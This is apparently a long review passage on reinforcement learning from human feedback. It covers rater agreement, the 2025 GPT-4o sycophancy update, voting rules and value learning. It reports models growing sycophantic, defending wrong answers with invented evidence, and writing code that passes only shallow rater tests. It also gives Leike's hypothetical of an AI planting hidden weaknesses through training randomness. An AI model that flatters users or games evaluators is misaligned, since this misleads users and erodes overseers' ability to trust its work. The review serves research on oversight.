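Raters' preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, LMArena voters, who had asked the questions themselves, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

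A weak preference can still have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns g more than every answer that corrects it. If the starting model agrees with a share p of the time, the trained policy agrees with a share:

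p′ = p exp(g/β) / ( p exp(g/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5 per cent of the time, so g is about 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the starting model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers and β is 0.1, the trained policy agrees in 40 per cent. Halving β raises that to 65 per cent. If the starting model is strong on the subject and agrees in only 1 per cent of its answers, the trained policy agrees in 2.7 per cent with β at 0.1.

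For rewards that vary, as they do in practice, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections. This average heavily weights the highest rewards, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, which made policies drift towards it in every configuration they tried.

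One proposal is to penalise agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. But it defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so a developer would have to detect which beliefs are false, and raters are least reliable when this is hard to do.

The problem persists when models replace raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a judging model whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often it does. Even without any training, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

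### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no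 experiment that separated their effects, so the button signal's contribution is unknown.

The tests before release measured approval too. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, having recognised a fault they could not define. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to letting such judgements block a release even when the measurements look good.

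Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggest why approval ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy. They compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently sycophantic and to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9 per cent for the accuracy-first version, 59.6 per cent for the default and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version. In separate studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and 198 used one for feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

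Users rated the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the default. Ratings like these would therefore push a model away from bluntness, but they might do little to reveal a later, large increase in sycophancy. However, the participants discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so they were not choosing falsehoods over truths. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions.

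### Wrong answers that look right

A false answer backed by a good argument is harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes such answers more common. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Another wrote programs, which raters could run and had ten minutes to check. The raters earned more for correct judgements.

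In the story task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on LMArena votes. For programs, a pilot study had shown that raters typically tried two or three simple tests, so the reward was for passing the two simplest tests available. Training raised approval but hardly improved correctness:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
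|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not being lazy.

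Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. It cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly.

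Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with LMArena votes, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, though they noted that the program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

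In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers explained that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long document. Raters do sometimes lack that time, but the original paper had presented the training as standard practice. The story task is still good evidence of what training teaches when the reward cannot depend on the truth, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens. The critique affects the programming result less, because a reward for passing simple tests closely resembles what the raters checked.

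### Mistakes that humans would find

In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described the underlying problem as one of generalisation. When raters mark down the mistakes they notice, a system could learn to avoid all mistakes or only those that humans would find. Both lessons fit the comparisons equally well, as with the coin in CoinRun.

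Wiblin, the interviewer, asked what would happen if raters caught nine out of ten of a model's lies and accidentally rewarded the tenth. Most people treated this way would develop a general aversion to lying, but a model might learn which lies succeed. Leike said that nobody knew and that researchers should run experiments to find out.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described one such experiment. A small model, the teacher, stood in for the fallible human. It learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model trained on those labels. The larger model should beat its teacher if it learned the task itself, but not if it learned to imitate the teacher. It did considerably better than its teacher on a range of ordinary language tasks, but hardly any better when the task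 was to predict which answer people prefer.

Leike took this as some evidence that plain human comparisons will stop working once models know more than their raters. He noted that people and small models make different mistakes, so the argument is only an analogy.

Inspecting a model's internal activity might show which lesson it has learned. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs. A model that has learned to write what raters accept may have no internal signal that marks its mistakes.

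### Is judging easier than doing?

In his 2018 research agenda, Leike assumed that many tasks are easier to judge than to do, and he later defended the claim at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies can assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

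His most relevant example is the review of papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision because both missed the same error. The safety researchers in *TASTE* at first agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

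Leike himself listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone with the right program can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the contents without laboratory equipment, and he observed that such markets often fill with poor products.

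The most important exception for training is work made to deceive the judge. Leike gave the example of an AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would find nothing wrong with the code. Leike thought that if the code were too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

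Most of his favourable examples involve work that nobody has optimised against the judge, or a referee and a scoreboard that nobody can influence. Reinforcement learning removes this protection, because it searches for whatever the judge rewards. The robot hand showed that a system can mislead the judge without intending to. Judging a typical piece of work may well be easier than producing it, but the work that training selects may still be too hard to judge.

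### Helping raters to judge

If raters miss flaws, a model can point them out. Checking that a reported bug is real is much easier than finding every bug in a program. In a 2022 study of models that criticise their own answers, Saunders and colleagues reported that raters found about 50 per cent more flaws with help from these critiques. In his essay, Leike called this effect surprisingly strong, because the task was not hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were. He suggested that the raters might not have been very careful, or that even a fairly weak model can notice flaws at random.

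A model that finds more flaws does not necessarily help people judge better. Leike's 2024 talk covered a later project in which people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and a model learned to describe them. The model missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, though the test bugs were the same kind it had trained on. The researchers then asked people to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. People who had the model's critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

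A critic can also detect a flaw and not report it. The self-criticism study compared how often a model could detect that an answer was flawed with how often it could name the flaw. Leike's essay reports that the gap was surprisingly small, which suggests that models were mostly reporting the flaws they detected. But the gap did not shrink in larger models.

Another approach is to train models to give answers that are easy to check. Leike described a game in which researchers trained three models using primary-school mathematics problems. They trained one to write correct solutions that would convince a small checking model, another to write wrong solutions that would convince it, and the checker to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged correctness faster and more accurately. When the researchers trained the solver only to be correct, people's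 accuracy fell. However, the solver trained to be easy to check was much worse at solving problems than the researchers thought it could have been.

Explanations may do harm if the model wasn't trained to make them checkable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Those who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, accepted more of its answers as correct. Each group had only 25 people, but the result fits the story task, where training made the arguments for wrong answers more persuasive.

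Recursive reward modelling repeats assisted judgement in stages. Raters first train a simple assistant whose work they can check, such as one that reports bugs. They then use it to judge harder work, such as whole programs, and train another system on those judgements. That system can help them judge still harder work. At each stage, raters and their assistants together must be able to judge what the next system produces. The critique experiments test only one such step, and the evidence that this step improves raters' verdicts is inconclusive.

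Leike did not expect the method to work indefinitely, and hoped only that it would go far enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. He also acknowledged that protecting against hidden errors in this way means rejecting some good work. Suppose a system writes a program that works only if a certain large number is prime, and it has a reliable "intuition" about this but no proof. An assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the rater then has to reject the program even if it is correct.

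### Modelling what raters believe

A developer can correct the interpretation of the rater's feedback instead of correcting the rater. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand as their starting example. If the rater approved because they believed the hand was holding the ball, their feedback is good evidence that they value grasping, and the mistake is to treat it as approval of what the hand was really doing.

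They assume that a person values behaviour for certain features. With two features, the true value of a clip and the rater's score for it are:

true value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

rater's score = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂

R₁ and R₂ are how much the rater likes each feature. λ is the degree to which a feature is present, and ε is the degree to which the rater believes it is. In this example, the first feature is "grasps the ball" and the second is "close to the ball". The rater believes both are fully present in the misleading clip and scores it 10, so R₁ + R₂ = 10. In another clip, the rater can see that the hand is close but not grasping and scores it 1, so R₂ = 1 and R₁ = 9. The misleading clip shows only closeness, so its true value is 1, and training on that value would no longer reward the trick.

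The second clip is essential because, from the first alone, we couldn't rule out that the rater cared only about closeness. Lang and Forré prove that we can recover the true values when the rater's beliefs vary enough across clips to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

Their work is theoretical. To apply it, a developer has to know which features the rater cares about, what the rater believes about each clip and what really happened. When people cannot define a concept, nobody can list those features. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the rater can be enough if the rater's features can be written as weighted sums of the model's features. They suggest that large pretrained models might supply such features, but they did not test this on a real system.

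## When raters disagree about what the word means

Two people can read the same answer, understand it fully and still disagree about whether it is helpful. Correcting for what raters can see and know does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that they all want the same thing. A reward model gives each answer one number, as if all its raters were judging a single concept. The simplest way to check that assumption is to measure how often two people pick the same answer from a pair. If they chose at random, they would agree half the time.

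### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues kept the fullest records, in their 2020 project on summaries. They drew 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's questions from a shared pool and sometimes answered the questions themselves. Agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, when the least proficient raters compared the most similar summaries, to about 85 per cent, when the best raters compared the easiest pairs.

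Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates for InstructGPT's answers. Bai and colleagues let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and reported lower agreement, which they called poor. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset about harmful answers, reports that its researchers and raters at first disagreed about as often.

| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
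|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | a rater and a researcher | 77% |
| | two researchers | 73% |
| | two raters | 72% |
| Answers to instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | two raters who supplied training data | 73% |
| | two other raters | 77% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Bai and colleagues) | a rater and a researcher | about 63% |
| Harmlessness (*BeaverTails*) | raters and researchers, at first | 60–70% |
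| | raters and researchers, two months later | 88–92% |

These figures don't show which concepts people share most widely, because the pairs differed in difficulty and the *BeaverTails* raters labelled answers as harmful or harmless instead of comparing them. In the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, raters and researchers agreed on the most cheerful story 44 per cent of the time, but they were choosing from four options, so chance agreement would be 25 per cent.

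The 73 per cent agreement between two researchers judging summaries may be the most informative figure, because they had written the definition of a good summary themselves.

### Carelessness and real differences

Raters can disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views, and agreement rates alone can't show which. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one rater's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. Random mistakes alone would produce almost the same improvement. If everyone, researchers included, independently gives the right answer 83 per cent of the time, two people agree 72 per cent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person about 78 per cent of the time.

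But the figures would be the same if nobody ever made a mistake and 17 per cent of people, drawn at random for each pair, held a different view. Taking a majority vote would then suppress a minority opinion instead of correcting mistakes.

Showing a rater the same pair again can help separate slips from different views. A rater who slipped will often choose differently the second time, while a rater with a different view will repeat the choice and show the same taste on related pairs. Comparing agreement within groups and between them also helps, as *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests. If researchers agree with each other and raters agree with each other, but the two groups often disagree, they probably have different concepts. The summary project shows no sign of this, since all three agreement rates are close.

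Discussion is another way to test whether raters mean different things by a word, because people usually correct a mistake once someone points it out. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95 per cent of the time on summaries they had discussed. This suggests they largely shared a concept, although people may also give way to a confident colleague.

Agreement rose in *BeaverTails* after early disputes about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful, and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. These disputes were about what "harmless" means, not careless mistakes. The researchers replaced their criteria, which they had come to see as too simple, and discussed questions with the raters' managers almost daily. By the end, raters could apply the project's definition, but that doesn't show that they had all shared one beforehand.

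Whether such training is a good idea depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. A rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong if the job is to extend their judgement, but is casting a legitimate vote if raters have authority. Training away the disagreement in that second case defeats the purpose of giving raters authority.

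### One reward model for a mixed group

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when raters differ and the model can't tell who is choosing. The paper assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, that comparisons are unlimited and that the model can give each answer any score. Under these conditions, the model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

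The result follows from the Bradley–Terry model, whose training converges when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their choices, with A's reward set to zero, gives:

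| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but B gets the highest reward because raters always prefer it to C. The fitted model predicts that only 37 per cent of raters prefer A to B, when 55 per cent do. Reinforcement learning then magnifies B's advantage. If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three answers and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.1, the trained policy gives B 99.5 per cent of the time.

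Small decisions about the data can reverse this outcome. Without C, A would win. A would also win if the researchers had sampled nine paraphrases of A instead of one, because B would then lose more of its comparisons. Language models produce such near-duplicates all the time, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research. One remedy they describe is giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set.

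A third way to get A is to collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which many developers do to remove noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, which is called the Copeland rule. Removing the minority's judgements can therefore decide which group of raters the model follows.

Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. They score all answers with the same network weights, so fitting one comparison affects the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

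### The case for and against the compromise

Critics of the Borda count object that an option can lose even when a majority likes it best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours. Three of the five like blue best, but red wins, which the paper calls counterintuitive. The winner can also depend on an option that nobody would choose, as it depends on C here.

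Defenders of the Borda count can reply that A is the worst answer for 45 per cent of raters, while B is everyone's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over those with strong but narrow support. That may be a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, but it also means a bland answer can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

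Neither majority voting nor the Borda count takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information, while the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but it loses four comparisons out of five. With only two options, both rules leave the information out.

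Giving strong preferences more weight has its own risks. The people who feel most strongly may be extremists, and raters would have a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count is already open to manipulation. If the raters who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 0.725 to 0.45 and A wins. Just over a third of all raters would have to coordinate to do this, which is possible among users voting on a public website.

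### Who disagrees, and about what

Most published comparisons come without information about the people who made them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected this information for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, then had them talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a sliding scale. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

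Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread across the scale. People also differed in which answers they liked when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and they did not all like the same answers.

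The choice of raters changed which models ranked highest. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower in Asia. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans instead of a representative 100, the American sample as a whole was slightly better off, but its non-white members were worse off.

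People in the American sample each saw four models, and no model was their top choice more than 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. This overstates how much people's values conflict, because they asked about different things and each model's answers varied in quality. All participants also spoke English, and answers were limited to about 50 words.

In the project behind the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) controlled the choices more tightly. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used everyday requests, such as travel tips or writing help, and offered answers that deliberately reflected different values, including traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression.

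People varied widely within every country, although the largest number were near the middle. But nearly all the English answers from the 21 language models in the study leaned secular and towards self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of a model's four answers was traditional, or none emphasised security.

A high agreement rate may therefore only show that the answers were alike, because raters can't reveal a disagreement about religion if every answer is secular. Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on comparisons of these varied answers learned to favour a chosen value and beat the original model in 70 to 90 per cent of contests, while models trained on ordinary sets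 hardly changed. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers but doesn't measure what people would prefer.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see whether people disagree about a pair instead of guessing from a single choice.

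### Predicting a spread of rewards

One response is to have the reward model report disagreement. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A large σ moves the predicted probability closer to 50 per cent and means that people value the answer very differently. A cautious developer can then train on a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. If two answers both have a mean of 1 but standard deviations of 0.2 and 2, their 1st percentiles are about 0.5 and −3.7, so training would avoid the second, more divisive answer.

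The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the mixture. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. A cautious version of the new model, which gives each answer a mean and standard deviation, did so 20 per cent of the time. Another cautious version, which gives a probability to each of a fixed set of rewards, did so 13 per cent of the time. Both cautious versions were 66 per cent accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

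Different instructions caused the disagreement in that test, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values. A wide spread also doesn't show whether raters disagree or are careless. And being cautious is a way of settling disputes. In the example with three answers, caution would favour B even more strongly, because people disagree about A.

### Separate models and other voting rules

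If each group in the example had its own reward model, all users would get the answer they prefer, A for 55 per cent and B for 45 per cent. Developers can sort raters into groups by background or by past choices. They can also describe each person as a mixture of a few common tastes, which takes only a handful of comparisons per person. These methods work only if the groups differ in ways that a model can learn. Prolific, for instance, tried sorting raters by taste, but its predictions did not improve.

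Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Some questions also can't be answered separately for each person. Whether a model should help with a dangerous request affects people other than the person asking, so somebody has to decide for everyone.

For such cases, developers can choose a voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that changing the loss function used to fit the reward model changes which rule the model applies. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of ranking three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one person all the power. Under the Borda count, an irrelevant option can change how two others are ranked. Majority voting avoids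 this but can produce a cycle, even if every rater's own preferences are consistent.

A maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing an answer at random. It sets the probabilities so that no answer or mixture of answers would win more than half of its comparisons against the lottery. In the example, A gets a probability of 1. If three answers beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by comparing its answers with those from versions of itself, without giving each answer a single reward.

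### How much comparisons can lose

Comparisons may also lead to an answer that people like much less on average than the best one available. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assumed that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in benefit multiplied by a number k. The higher k is, the more reliably users pick the answer they prefer. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best policy's average benefit to that of the policy the method trains.

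Suppose k is 5, and a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The first group chooses the special answer 99 per cent of the time, and the second group chooses it 38 per cent of the time because they hardly care. Overall it wins half its comparisons, as every other answer does, so the data don't distinguish it from the rest. Yet its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

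Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

This limit is about 2.5 when k is 5, and Nash learning reaches it. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of the limit, about 6.4, if the policy can move any distance from the starting model. If the policy has to stay close to that model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k.

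*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. They analysed a version that caps extreme rewards and showed that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to k, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. This favours collecting comparisons of a model's own answers over reusing comparisons of another model's.

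These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and then measured how satisfied each group would be. The worst-served group would have got 28 per cent more benefit from the single policy that was best for it than it got from Nash learning. A method that adapts to group membership, and works even when groups overlap, cut this gap to 8 per cent. Coffee is an easy case, though, because people can say how much they like it and one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

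Collecting more than one comparison from each rater could also reduce the loss. When raters split evenly over a pair, one choice from each can't show whether they are all indifferent or whether two groups have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences vary. Most raters already make many more than two, but researchers can use the extra comparisons this way only if the data records who made each choice, which Anthropic's published comparisons do not.

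## Whether values can be learned from human judgments

Besides helpfulness, people care about kindness, fairness and a good life, which they can also recognise but not define. Some researchers hope that machines can learn these concepts from human judgments, as Hopper learned the backflip. Learning such a concept is different from acting on it, since someone can know what would be kind and not do it. Long before the backflip experiment, people were already arguing about whether a machine could learn such concepts.

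### Smiles and happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued against controlling intelligent machines with laws, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. He said that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He proposed training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced the actions that caused it.

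The plan resembles the reward models that appeared sixteen years later. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and to consider health and wealth. He warned against reducing all this to one number, such as average happiness, because that could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard argued that this scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face, a distinction that even a simple neural network can learn.

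Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), replied that telling two things apart is not the same as knowing which of them belongs in a category. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It later encounters a molecular smiley face. The training labels are consistent with both a category that includes this face and one that excludes it.

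An enormous number of categories can fit the same labelled images. There are 2^p possible black-and-white images with p pixels, and a category can include or exclude each one, so there are 2^(2^p) possible categories. With only four pixels, there are 16 images and 65,536 categories. Each labelled image halves the number of categories still possible, so labels for ten of the 16 images leave 64 categories, one for every way of sorting the other six images. Yudkowsky's example was an image of 65,536 pixels, for which no practical number of labels would come close to identifying the category. Which of the remaining categories a system learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others.

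This counting argument applies equally to cats, so it cannot show by itself that values are hard to learn. Neural networks have learned to recognise cats in pictures they have never seen, so their inductive bias must match ours fairly well for some categories. Yudkowsky also needs to claim that values are harder to learn than cats, because the boundary of a category like "smile" depends on what people want it for. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone who wants a machine to make people smile would not accept more paintings. Labelled photographs give little indication of which purpose the labeller had in mind.

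Even a perfect smile detector would not be enough, because a machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard's additional measures would make this less rewarding, but a happy voice and a good income are also only signs that someone's life is going well.

### Leike's case for fuzzy goals

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike based his case that AI can learn human values partly on the summarisation experiments of 2020. He called them the first convincing proof that RLHF works on language models and can train them towards a fuzzy, somewhat ambiguous goal. He wrote that learning human values, which are also fuzzy, should in theory not be fundamentally different from learning to recognise a cat in an image. It had been unclear whether training a policy against such a fuzzy concept would work in practice, and nobody had clearly shown this at scale before the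 summarisation experiments.

His other main reason was pretraining. A few years earlier, general AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, and developers would have had to teach those agents what people care about and how people think. Language models learn about both in detail during pretraining. InstructGPT's training took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 practice episodes, few enough that people could have judged every episode themselves.

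Values are harder to learn from human judgments than the concept of a cat. People agree about nearly every picture of a cat, and in a doubtful case someone could go and look at the animal. People who disagree about what is fair have nothing comparable to check. Wittgenstein's comparison of a concept to a blurred picture fits ethics better than it fits cats. Summaries are a closer parallel because people do disagree about them, but the raters had a source text to check and detailed instructions on what to look for.

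Pretraining is a better answer to Yudkowsky. A model that has learned from what people write about art, happiness and plastic surgery has many hints about why they care about smiles, whereas Hibbard's photographs would have contained almost none. The post *alignment is proven tractable* quotes an older statement of the difficulty, that no programming language has a term for happiness that a programmer could use to make a machine promote it. It argues that language models have made the problem tractable, though not easy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise learning values from preferences, but they too think that language models may capture much of the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest". They found the models of the time unreliable on subtler moral questions.

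However, a pretrained model has learned several concepts that could explain a rater's choices, including what people praise, what is good for them, what they say they value and what they choose. Pretraining makes the model much more likely to have the intended concept, but the comparisons still have to distinguish it from similar ones. Leike cautioned that the favourable results came from systems that were not yet smarter than people, and that this success might not carry over to harder conditions.

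### How values differ from a backflip

A backflip takes about a second, so a rater can see all of it in a short clip, but a clip that short cannot show whether someone is loyal. A person who hands a friend ten pounds may be keeping a promise, giving a present or paying a bribe, depending on what happened earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual reward function, which scores each moment separately, cannot easily express a wish to keep promises. The reward for handing over the money can depend on the promise only if the description of the present situation includes that promise.

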